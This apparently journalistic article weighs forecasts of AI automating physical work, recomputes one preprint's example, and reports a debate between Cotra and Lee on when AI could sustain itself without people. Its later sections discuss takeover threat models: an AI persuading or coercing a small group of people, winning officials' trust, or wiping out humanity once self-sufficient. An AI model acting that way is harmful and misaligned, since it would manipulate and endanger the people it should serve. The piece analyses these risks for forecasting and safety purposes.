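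In an example from Bara's preprint, machines could do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92 years. The 92 years is an illustration, and small changes to the inputs move it by decades. Bara assumed that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. His introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, but the example uses 10<sup>22</sup> per year, which is about 32 million times too small. The example also assumes only a billion hours of labor a year, enough for 500,000 full-time workers, whereas about 2 billion people do mostly physical work.

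| Version of the example | Years until machines could do all physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| With computing counted per second | 6 |
| Also with 2 billion physical workers | 47 |
| Also with computing that doubles every year | 14 |

None of these is a good forecast either, because the model treats computing as the only obstacle. Robots also need training data, durable hands and factories to build them.

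### Changing the world without robots

All of these models measure economic output, but AI could transform the world in other ways. Karnofsky thought AI might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, some of which don't require AI to do most of what human brains do.

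If AI sped up research, somebody would still have to run the experiments, but science needs few people compared with the whole economy. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, or roughly one worker in 400. AI could therefore direct human technicians in laboratories long before robots could replace them. People or machines would still have to build any new technology, so the case for transformation through faster research is strongest for inventions that need little construction, such as medicines, software and better AI.

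Persuasion needs even less equipment. Political and religious movements have transformed societies by winning over people, who then did the physical work. An AI that could change how people voted, or win the trust of officials, would need only text or a voice. But it would have to be far more persuasive than human campaigners, and stay persuasive once people knew they were being targeted.

AI military planning could also matter without general-purpose robots, because armies already have soldiers, missiles and vehicles. An AI that chose targets and moved supplies much faster than an opponent's staff could make existing forces more effective. Autonomous weapons are robots, but many, such as drones that fly into their targets, don't need dexterity. Planning can't make up for a large shortage of ammunition, however, so its effect depends partly on how closely matched the two sides are.

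*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links, or bottlenecks, delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the risks, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Economic takeoff requires automating nearly every link, but an attacker who misuses a powerful AI may need only to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Past attacks have done much less damage than that. In 2017 the NotPetya malware shut down shipping terminals and factories in many countries, and the US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. That was about 0.01% of the world's output that year. An attack would have to be thousands of times worse to rival the industrial revolution in scale, and people would be repairing the damage throughout. A man-made pandemic could be that bad. Releasing one takes physical work, but a few people could do it. So the case that AI could be transformative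 without robots is strong for risks and shifts in power, and weaker for a lasting rise in living standards.

### Could AI sustain itself without people?

Self-sufficiency is a much higher standard for AI than transforming the world. In Asterisk's debate, Ajeya Cotra of METR defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep running and expanding if every person died. It would have to operate the power plants, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the machines that do all this. She cares about self-sufficiency partly because an AI that deliberately wiped out humanity would seem to need it.

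Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a median of 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He bases this partly on sidewalk delivery robots. When he wrote about them six years earlier, they seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they have not spread that widely.

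Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people do the work that keeps today's AI systems running. Suppose the number is 30 million. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed does about eight hours of human work, so replacing those workers would take about 30 million robots. If each robot lasted three years, factories would have to make 10 million a year to maintain that fleet. Denain and Rivière consider that rate plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumps in 2027. Expanding the AI population would take more robots, but robots' limited abilities may be a bigger obstacle than their number.

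Lee doubts that current humanoids are close to having the necessary skills. He says their hands can't match human touch and precision, and that a prototype may run for an hour or two and need repairs after days, while a human body can work for decades. He also thinks the last tasks to be automated are scattered, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings and fixing an unexpected problem at one particular mine in Chile. Cotra imagines millions of robots helped by only thousands of people, but Lee thinks far more people would be needed.

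Cotra suspects that robots are held back mainly by their "brains". If so, better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. People have long worked through remote manipulators, which supports her view but doesn't show how long a humanoid will last. Tesla's trouble with fragile touch sensors supports Lee, though he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

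A lack of practical knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work by then, because it is profitable to automate, or that AI will be able to learn it quickly by trial and error.

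She also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoids. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built airplanes that outdo birds in some ways but still can't build a bird.

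Lee and Cotra agree more about the earlier stage, when AI directs human labor. Lee thinks an AI could technically run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything. It would take tens of millions of people, though, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra is most concerned about when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, since an AI might then need only a small group of people it had coerced or won over. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people each one needs, and track how the total changes.
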